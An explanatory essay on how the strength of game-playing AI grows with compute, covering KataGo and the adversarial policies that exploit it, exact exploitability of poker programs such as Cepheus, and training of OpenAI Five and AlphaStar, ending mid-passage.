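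The public run's ratings come from more than two million games, all between KataGo networks, so the site warns that they may be mildly inflated. The run pairs a variety of networks to limit the problem. Both sides also get the same number of visits per move, which favours large networks because they get more computing time. The site suggests correcting for this by counting each doubling of speed as about 150 to 250 Elo points.

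This correction can cancel much of an apparent improvement. On day 117 of the earlier run, the 40-block network was 158 points stronger than a 20-block network trained on the same games. By Wu's formula for compute, it also took about twice as long to evaluate a position. With equal time, the two networks would have been about equally strong, or the smaller one would have been somewhat stronger.

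### Why doubling search gains more in Go than in chess

A gain of 150 to 250 rating points per doubling of search equals roughly 500 to 830 points per tenfold increase. AlphaGo Zero's gain was close to the lower end of that range. Search raised its rating 2,130 points above that of its network alone. If the program searched as fast as the smaller version had in training, it made about 20,000 passes in five seconds, so each doubling added about 150 points on average. In chess, by comparison, Komodo's gain had fallen to 51 points by the last doubling tested.

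Part of the difference comes from draws. In chess, a small advantage often isn't enough to avoid a draw, but in Go a lead of half a point wins the game. As both Go players make fewer mistakes, the final margin varies less from game to game, so a small advantage in skill decides more of the games. Better play therefore tends to widen rating gaps in Go and narrow them in chess.

Go programs also appear to have had more room to improve. Go players measure differences in skill in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player places on the board before the game begins. In *Strength as error distribution*, a contributor called moha estimated how many stones KataGo would need for an even game against a perfect player. Suppose that each of a player's n moves loses a random number of points, independently of the others, and that the losses have an average of μ and a standard deviation (a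 measure of spread) that is also μ. Over a game,

average total loss = n · μ

standard deviation of the total = √n · μ

so the average total loss is √n times the standard deviation. When moha changed the komi by two points, KataGo's estimated winning chances changed by about 12.5 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. With 150 moves per player, √n is about 12, so KataGo would lose a little over 50 points per game compared with perfect play, or about 3.8 stones. Another contributor, who measured how many points extra search was worth, arrived at about 3.5.

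A third contributor, gennan, converted stones into Elo. KataGo estimated Black's chance of winning at 44% from an empty board and 6.2% if Black passed on the first move, which is roughly the same as giving up one stone. The difference is about 430 Elo points. At that rate, 3.5 stones are worth about 1,500 Elo points, and the true distance would be larger because each stone is worth more Elo as play improves. Gennan also guessed that if every doubling of search beyond 1,000 visits gained one point on the board, KataGo might approach perfect play at about 10¹⁵ visits, or about 50,000 years per move on ordinary hardware.

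These are informal estimates from 2020, and moha warned against taking them too seriously. Mistakes are not independent, since a player who misunderstands a fight may get several moves in a row wrong. Results in handicap games also depend on special training. Wu reports that teaching KataGo to play with and against handicaps could change these results by 400 to 700 Elo points, depending on which side had the training, while hardly affecting its strength in even games.

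### Opponents that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

Estimates from ordinary games also assume that the opponent isn't looking for the program's particular weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to look for such weaknesses in KataGo. Each adversary started from random play and learned from games against fixed versions of KataGo, first weak ones and then stronger ones. It trained only on its own moves. Its search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's parameters.

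Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count as territory if enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones can't escape capture. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's area and waited for it to pass. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

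They repeated the training against this protected version and got an adversary with a different method. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99%, and it often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's own training compute. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games:

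| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but far less than its ordinary ratings would suggest. The adversary's score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, and its score of 72% to a lead of about 160. KataGo therefore gained about 460 points from eleven doublings of search, or roughly 30 to 50 points per doubling, allowing for the small number of games. The KataGo project's usual figure is 150 to 250 points per doubling, but that is for a few hundred visits per move. Each doubling may add less in very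 long searches, so the adversary may not explain the whole difference.

The adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle, which Elo ratings cannot describe. KataGo's rating is an average over opponents that play much as it does, so the rating can rise for years without showing whether some other strategy would reliably beat KataGo. The adversary's wins show that KataGo is highly exploitable, but they give only a lower bound on its exploitability, because another opponent might exploit it more.

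People can learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. The forum's estimate was that a perfect player could give KataGo fewer than four, but that estimate assumed many small, independent mistakes and did not account for losing a huge group in one move.

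At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Human players have also used the strategy to beat both programs.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing rings of stones, but in a slightly different way. The attacker now needed more compute than before for each percentage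 point of win rate, and the researchers think that training KataGo much more on such positions might eventually make exploiting it take too much compute to be practical.

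## Poker programs, abstraction size and exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. The adversary that beat KataGo gave only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, but in one form of poker researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Poker therefore offers a second kind of evidence about the returns to compute, one that doesn't depend on which other programs are in the rating pool.

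Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A strategy in this game is a set of probabilities for the three moves. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the loser of each game pays the winner one point. An opponent who knows these probabilities should always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest. The average gain is

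1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 point per game

No other reply gains more, so the strategy's exploitability is 1/4. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, because every reply to it breaks even. In general,

exploitability = v − u

where v is the average result that optimal play guarantees and u is the strategy's average result against its best response, the opponent's most profitable reply. The poker dealer has an advantage, so researchers average over both seats, which makes v zero.

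Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, so it never loses on average if the players take turns in each seat, but it may not win much either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would beat that opponent every game. The average result of a match between the random player and the rock player would therefore not show that the rock player is so exploitable.

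### Hold'em and its simplified versions

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mbb/g. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that open each hand. A player who always folds loses a whole big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, or 750 mbb/g on average. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) gives 50 mbb/g as the least a strong professional should aim to win.

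Most of the exact measurements come from heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns over five shared cards in three stages, with four rounds of betting. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, counting situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards as one. The version of no-limit hold'em used in computer competitions, where players can bet as many of their chips as they like, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

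Until 2015, both games were too large to solve directly, so researchers solved a simplified version, called an abstraction. They sorted hands into buckets by their strength and their chance of improving, and the program played every hand in a bucket the same way. For no-limit games they also allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all of a player's chips, and treated any other bet as the most similar allowed one. The program then used its solution of the simplified game to play the real one. More compute allowed a finer abstraction, with more buckets and bet sizes.

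### Learning from regret

The usual way to solve the simplified game is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself and tracks its regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done with that action than with the strategy it used.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the program starts by always playing scissors and its opponent plays rock. The program loses a point. Rock would have tied, which is one point better, and paper would have won, which is two points better. The regrets are now 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The program chooses its next strategy by a rule called regret matching:

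probability of an action = its positive regret / the sum of all positive regrets

It therefore plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. If the opponent now plays scissors, this strategy loses 1/3 of a point on average. Rock would have scored 4/3 more, paper 2/3 less and scissors 1/3 more. The total regrets become 7/3, 4/3 and 1/3, so the next probabilities are 7/12, 4/12 and 1/12. When both players learn this way, their current strategies can keep changing, but their average strategies approach the equilibrium of playing each move with probability 1/3.

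A poker strategy has far too many combinations of actions to keep a regret for each. CFR instead keeps separate regrets at every decision point. It weights the results there by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to that point, assuming that the player tries to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of these separate regrets. After T rounds of updates, each player's average regret is at most

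Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoffs, |I| is the number of decision points for that player, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The two players' average strategies can be no further from equilibrium than the sum of their average regrets.

The guaranteed error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. This is a power law, like the ones in the rating experiments, but it is only an upper limit on the error, and real programs can improve faster. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that the program can return to an action as soon as it becomes useful. It also gives later strategies more weight in the average. CFR+ has the same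 square-root guarantee as CFR, but in tests on random games with 1,000 actions per player, it reduced exploitability to 0.001 in 83 updates, to 0.0001 in 331, and to 0.000001 in 4,836. The last hundredfold reduction took about 15 times as many updates. Ordinary CFR needed 510 updates to reach 0.001 and had not reached 0.0001 after 10,000.

### What a larger abstraction gains

For years, nobody knew how exploitable the leading hold'em programs were. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and the direct method of finding a best response visits every one. Even at three billion states per second, this would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues sped up the calculation by grouping the states by what both players can see and reusing results within each group. It then took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

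They found that larger abstractions consistently gave less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns. The pattern held for each of the four ways of grouping hands that they tested. But their results also reflected a weakness in the training method, covered below. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, developed a method called CFR-BR that finds the least exploitable strategy an abstraction allows. Their results, together with a later solution of the full game, show more clearly what is gained from a larger abstraction:

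| Version of limit hold'em | Decision points | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 buckets | 96,056 | 218 |
| 3 buckets | 476,934 | 176 |
| 10 buckets | 57 million | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier buckets forgotten | 57 million | 61 |
| Abstraction of Hyperborean, a 2011 competition program | 5.8 billion | 41 |
| Full game, without duplicates | 14 trillion | 1 |

From 2 buckets to 10, exploitability falls by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in decision points. From the 9,000-bucket abstraction to the Hyperborean one, it falls by only about a fifth for each tenfold increase. Choosing better buckets, by moving from the 10-bucket version to the 9,000-bucket version, cut exploitability by a third with no increase in size. That is about as much as the hundredfold increase in size that followed. The 9,000-bucket version drops the record of which buckets a hand was in earlier and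 uses the space saved to distinguish current hands more finely.

The returns to compute increased sharply when programs moved from abstractions to solving the full game. If exploitability had kept falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase in decision points, going from 5.8 billion to 14 trillion would have left it at about 20 mbb/g, but it was actually 1 mbb/g. An abstraction forces the program to play different hands alike, which causes errors however long the program trains. Solving the full game removes these errors and leaves only the error from unfinished training.

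The number of decision points is only a rough measure of compute. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, say that in past experience, a thousand times as many decision points took at least a thousand times as much computation.

### How more detail or more training can backfire

A finer abstraction can also make a strategy more exploitable. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed this in Leduc hold'em, a small game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears after a round of betting. In the coarser abstraction, neither player could distinguish a jack from a queen in their own hand until the shared card appeared. The first player's solution had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a small bet per hand. When both players could tell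 all three ranks apart, exploitability rose to 360.

In a no-limit version, the effect of adding betting options was similarly hard to predict. When a player's only possible bet was all their chips, exploitability was 238. Also allowing pot-sized bets raised it to 373, but adding bets of half and twice the pot then lowered it to 94.

Waugh and colleagues use a small game to explain the problem. This table shows the game reduced to two replies, and the numbers are the first player's winnings.

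| | Reply c | Reply d |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | 0 |
| Action B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction leaves out action A and the opponent's reply d. The first player must choose B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. A finer abstraction restores A but still leaves out d. A now appears to win 8, so the player chooses it over B. In the full game, the opponent can reply with d, and A wins nothing. Adding A made the player worse off because it let the player exploit a limitation that the real opponent doesn't have.

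Waugh and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the player uses an abstraction but the opponent can use every strategy in the full game. They had expected such reversals to be common in larger poker games too, but Johanson and colleagues didn't find them in their tests of limit hold'em.

Longer training could make a program more exploitable. As CFR continued, the strategy kept approaching equilibrium in the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose. In the 2012 experiments, the exploitability of the 9,000-bucket strategy reached a low of 241 mbb/g within an hour and then rose to 289 mbb/g. The program was learning to play against an opponent limited by the same simplification, much as a chess network trained on its own games can learn to exploit its predecessor.

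CFR-BR avoids both problems by training the abstracted player against an opponent that sees every card distinction. Storing a complete strategy for that opponent would have taken 140 terabytes, so Johanson and colleagues calculated the best response for one part of the game at a time and then discarded it. With the same 9,000 buckets, this training method reduced exploitability from 289 to 61 mbb/g.

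### The near-solution of limit hold'em

In January 2015 the University of Alberta group announced Cepheus, which used CFR+ to solve limit hold'em without merging any hands that play differently. Not counting duplicates that differ only in the suits of the cards, the game has about 1.4 × 10¹³ decision points. The usual method would have needed 262 terabytes of storage. The group reduced this to 10.9 terabytes by rounding the stored numbers and compressing them.

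The calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years. It made 1,579 passes through the game, each taking about an hour. The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved, because a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, always using the best response. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. With a one-sided test at the 95% level, the smallest advantage that this player could expect to detect is about

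1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1 mbb/g

Cepheus is just below this threshold. Like a Connect Four program that matches a perfect solver, it has almost no room to improve against a worst-case opponent.

### Winnings against exploitability

Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play a million pairs of games against each of several older programs. In each pair the two sides swapped seats and played the same cards again, which reduces the effect of luck. This gives two measures of progress for the same programs:

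| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

(The CFR-BR strategy uses the same abstraction as the one measured at 41 mbb/g in the 2012 paper.)

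Programs improved on both measures over the whole period, but by different amounts, and sometimes one measure improved while the other worsened. In 2009, Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than its predecessor did, but it was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved a larger abstraction in separate pieces, which improved its ordinary play but gave no guarantee against a worst-case opponent. In 2012, CFR-BR cut exploitability by almost two thirds but did not measurably improve results against Cepheus.

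The final step, from Hyperborean 2011 to Cepheus, shows the difference between exploitability and match winnings most clearly. Cepheus's version of the game had about 2,400 times as many decision points. The extra computation reduced exploitability by 99%, but the gain in a direct match was only 8 mbb/g, less than a sixth of what a professional aims to win from a weaker player.

A less exploitable program can lose to a more exploitable one. In the 2012 experiments, CFR-BR strategies lost 17 to 26 mbb/g to ordinary CFR strategies that used the same abstractions but were three to five times as exploitable. CFR-BR strategies are designed for an opponent that can exploit every mistake, which the ordinary CFR strategies could not do.

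In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, exploitability and match results also did not always match for programs from different groups. Rockhopper finished first with an exploitability of 300 mbb/g. It beat one of the Alberta programs by 3 mbb/g, although that program's exploitability was only 135 mbb/g. Such small differences are also hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 games has a 95% confidence interval of 31 mbb/g, which is wider than the gap between Cepheus and any program in the table.

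Exploitability is a limited measure of strength because it assumes an opponent who knows the program's exact probabilities in every situation and can calculate the perfect reply. Johanson and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent without this knowledge could win the full amount. A program's worst-case loss can therefore differ from its results against the opponents it meets, and more compute can improve either one without improving the other.

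### No-limit hold'em and search during play

Calculating exploitability exactly is infeasible in no-limit hold'em. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead built a simple opponent called local best response. It looks up how the program would play each of the 1,326 possible private hands and uses this to work out how likely the program is to hold each one. It then chooses its most profitable action, assuming that neither player will bet again. Since it plays by the rules, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

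Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response on a player who always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best possible opponent wins about 50 big blinds per hand from this player. Local best response won 49 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet, but only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it tends to bet everything too early. Its estimates of how much a player can lose can therefore be well below the true amount.

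In the 2016 competition, fewer than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. Local best response won several big blinds per hand from the programs tested, which included the second- and third-placed ones. Each would have been far less exploitable if it had folded every hand. Most of this weakness came from merging different hands, and less from leaving out bet sizes. The programs had similar weaknesses and no way to exploit one another's, so their matches were close.

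Searching during play reduces the need for an abstraction. Once a hand is under way, a program needs to consider only the situations that can still arise, so it can examine them in more detail than it could for the whole game. But hidden cards make search harder than in chess. The value of a bet depends on which hands the opponent might hold, and that depends on how the opponent plays those hands. The program therefore has to solve for both players' strategies together, across all the hands they might have.

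Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, combined both approaches. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, it used a detailed strategy calculated in advance for the first half of each hand. This took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory. Later in the hand, Libratus solved the rest of the game during play. In January 2017 it defeated four professionals who specialised in heads-up no-limit hold'em. That game has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve the way Cepheus solved a game with about 10¹⁴, which took about 8 million core hours.

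DeepStack, a program from the Alberta group and its collaborators, searched from the start of each hand, looking a limited distance ahead and using neural networks to estimate what would follow. It beat a group of professionals, though not elite ones. *DeepStack* (2017) also reports that local best response, a test of exploitability, failed to beat the program. This result is the best evidence that search made no-limit programs less exploitable as well as better at beating people, but a stronger test might still find weaknesses.

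The professional matches don't show how much each increase in search improved play, because no program played them at different amounts of compute. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, also searched during play and beat elite professionals in six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, even a Nash equilibrium strategy can lose, so zero exploitability isn't a standard of perfect play, and Pluribus's strength has to be judged by its winnings.

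## Training compute and skill in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Hidden cards make search harder in poker, and search is harder still in real-time video games. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their units, choose among thousands of actions several times a second, and often play for ten minutes or more. Two programs from 2019, OpenAI Five in Dota 2 and AlphaStar in StarCraft II, reached professional level without search. A neural network picked each action directly, so their skill depended on training compute.

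### How OpenAI Five learned

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who collects gold and grows stronger during the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a program to play the game. Five copies of the same neural network, with 159 million parameters, controlled the five heroes. The program made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. For each decision, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

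The network started from random play and learned from its own games. It played 80% of them against its latest version and 20% against older versions, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them. The result of a game gives very little information about the 20,000 decisions in it, so OpenAI also rewarded the network for intermediate successes such as gaining gold or destroying buildings. OpenAI wrote that researchers had generally expected such long games to require new learning methods, but an existing method worked once the scale was large enough.

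OpenAI simplified Dota 2 by limiting the program to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written rules to choose which items to buy. The limit on heroes may matter less than it seems, because early in training a program that learned 80 heroes progressed only about 20% more slowly.

### TrueSkill ratings

OpenAI rated the program with TrueSkill, which gives each player two numbers, an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around the true skill, with a spread of β. Player 1 then beats player 2 with probability

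Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Elo uses a single number per player and a slightly different curve, but the units differ much more. Berner and colleagues set random play at 0 and report that a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of about 240, so one TrueSkill point is worth about 29 Elo points. This conversion is rough. With the settings that they list and little uncertainty about either player, the formula gives 92% for the same lead, which would make a TrueSkill point worth about 50 Elo points. The conversions below use 29.

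On this scale, a scripted program that could beat beginners was rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254. New versions mostly played reference programs within 10 points of their own rating. The range from 0 to 254 was therefore measured through a long chain of opponents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and such chains can exaggerate progress.

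Berner and colleagues plot TrueSkill against training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. The rating climbed quickly to 200, then more slowly, and began to climb faster again at around 600 petaflop/s-days. Around that point, the researchers had moved training to a major update of the game and given the program control of a new action. They think the faster climb came partly from the test, because they rated every version of the program in the final edition of the game, which put versions trained on earlier editions at a disadvantage.

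### Rerun

OpenAI changed the network, its inputs or the game more than twenty times during the ten months of training. It used techniques called surgery to preserve the program's skill through each change. For example, when the developers added inputs, they set the weights on the new connections to zero so the network would play exactly as before until it learned to use the new inputs.

To find out how these changes had affected training, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch between May and July 2019, using the final network design and game version from the start. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It used about 150 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five by its match against the world champions. Both compute figures cover only the processors that updated the networks, which accounted for about 30% of the cost.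 Playing the training games accounted for most of the rest.

| Day of Rerun | Updates (thousands of rounds) | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 15 | 210 |
| 20 | 23 | 232 |
| 33 | 43 | 245 |
| 42 | 54 | 258 |

By day 42 of about 55 days of training, Rerun had passed the rating of the OpenAI Five version that beat the champions. If Rerun used compute at a steady rate, it needed about 115 petaflop/s-days to do this, about a seventh of what OpenAI Five had used to reach that rating.

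The other six sevenths were partly useful, because those ten months of work produced the design that Rerun started with. Berner and colleagues estimate that training from scratch after every major change would have taken 40 months. Some of the training was still wasted. The original program levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, so the repeated surgery may have left it with a worse network. The figure of 770 is uncertain because it leaves out training that OpenAI discarded before its last restart.

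Rerun gives a cleaner measure of how skill grows with compute, because its network and batch size stayed the same. From 15,000 to 54,000 rounds of updates, compute grew 3.6-fold and its TrueSkill rating rose by 48 points. That is about 86 TrueSkill points, or roughly 2,500 Elo points, per tenfold increase in compute, which is five times the slope in Hex.

This slope is probably too steep to compare directly with the one in Hex. The reference programs came mostly from one family, and the rating in a single training run can rise faster with compute than it does along the compute frontier for a while, as it did in the Hex runs. OpenAI also changed some training settings during the run. The rating rose by only 13 points between 23,000 and 43,000 rounds, then by another 13 points in about half as many rounds, after OpenAI had reduced a bonus that encouraged random actions.

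A direct comparison between two versions of OpenAI Five also suggests that skill rose steeply with compute. OpenAI reported that the version which played the champions won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version, a lead of about 1,200 Elo points. The later version had used about six times as much compute, judging by the number of updates and the size of the network and ignoring changes in batch size. That gives about 1,500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The older version had not trained on the latest edition of the game, which probably made the gap larger.

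### Paying for faster training

OpenAI fitted this much training into months by running many games in parallel. Each update of the network averaged over a batch of one to three million decisions. A larger batch makes each update more accurate, but beyond a certain size the extra accuracy brings little benefit. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the trade-off with the equation

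(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S is the number of updates needed to reach some level of performance, E is the number of training examples needed, and S_min and E_min are the lowest possible values of each. With very small batches, training uses few examples but takes a very large number of updates. With very large batches, it takes few updates but uses a great many examples. At the critical batch size, both numbers are twice their minimum.

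Berner and colleagues tested batch sizes in smaller runs covering about the first week of training. With a batch eight times as large as the baseline, the program needed 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a TrueSkill rating of 175. Each update used about eight times as much compute, so the total compute needed was about 3.2 times as high. They had not tuned the learning rate for each batch size, which may have made the large batches look worse.

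The loss may also have been smaller later in training, since the speed-up seemed to grow with the rating. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* reports that the critical batch size usually grows at least tenfold during training, and its measurements suggest a value of at least 10 million for the full game of Dota 2. Even so, a project that needs results quickly can end up with a weaker program than a slower project that uses the same total compute.

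In Berner and colleagues' early tests, training could slow to half speed when the program learned from each piece of data two or three times instead of once.

### OpenAI Five against people

OpenAI Five's matches against strong human teams provide a check from outside the rating pool.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of game commentators | 2 | 1 |
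| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 | 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The program clearly improved against both professionals and its own earlier versions. But the teams and rules varied, and it won all of its last twelve games, so the results can't show how fast it was improving at the end.

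A few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days in an event called Arena. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. In 3,140 of those wins the human team quit early, and excluding these games its win rate was 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

The 42 human wins against OpenAI Five were unevenly distributed among teams. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Another team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking different parts of the map at once. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, which are harder to force against a team that split-pushes. GamesBeat reports that human teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, compared with 0.6% for all teams, though counting only teams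 that had won raises the figure.

OpenAI had expected people to look for such weaknesses. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* records that its earlier program for one-on-one Dota beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 in 2017, but OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit that program. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI as saying after Arena that nobody had found exploits that were easy to carry out. Four days of public play is a much weaker test than a trained adversary like the one that beat KataGo.

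### Why AlphaStar trained in a league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and produce armies, and a player loses when all their buildings are destroyed. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

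Strategies in StarCraft II can form cycles. For example, an early attack might beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence might beat the early attack, and investing in the economy might beat the strong defence. A program that trains only against itself could learn each of these in turn. Each new version would beat the one before, so a rating based on those games would keep rising, even though the program returns to its first strategy after three steps.

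Training against past versions helps to prevent such cycles. In the simplest form, called fictitious self-play, the program plays all of its past versions equally often. Most of these games teach it little, because it already wins nearly all of them. DeepMind's researchers instead chose opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the program's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 1 and the program wins 95%, 80% and 50% of its games against three past versions, it plays them in about 7%, 27% and 67% of its games.

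DeepMind also trained some AlphaStar agents specifically to find weaknesses in others. The full league had three main agents, one for each race, which trained to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters trained to find flaws in the main agents' play, and six league exploiters trained to find strategies that could beat the whole league. When an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league as a new opponent. DeepMind then reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the network trained on human games so that they would find new strategies.

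Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods in a simpler setting with one map and only Protoss players. The last column of the table shows the program's win rate against whichever of its past versions it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
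| Itself only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Itself and difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

A program trained only against itself reached almost the same rating as one also trained against difficult past versions. But the first program typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its past versions, which means it had forgotten how to beat some strategies. A chart of ratings against compute would hardly have shown this weakness.

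Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In the full league, nine of the twelve programs in training were exploiters, whose purpose was to make the three main agents stronger. Each exploiter had as much hardware as a main agent, so the exploiters used three quarters of the training compute.

In the final league's games between Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles of three programs that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, the first program beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 cycles involved main agents alone. Newer versions of the main agents consistently beat older ones, so a single rating describes their progress reasonably well, but it would describe the exploiters badly.

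Training a league with much less compute is difficult. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale. Giving the exploiters as many training steps as in the original would have taken more than ten days per round. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. Later projects modified the league to address such problems, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

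### AlphaStar on the public ladder

Each of the twelve programs in the full league trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips. The whole league therefore used about 46 chip-years, not counting the ordinary processors that ran the games.

DeepMind tested the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Players there have a match-making rating, or MMR. The researchers' approximation for the chance of winning is

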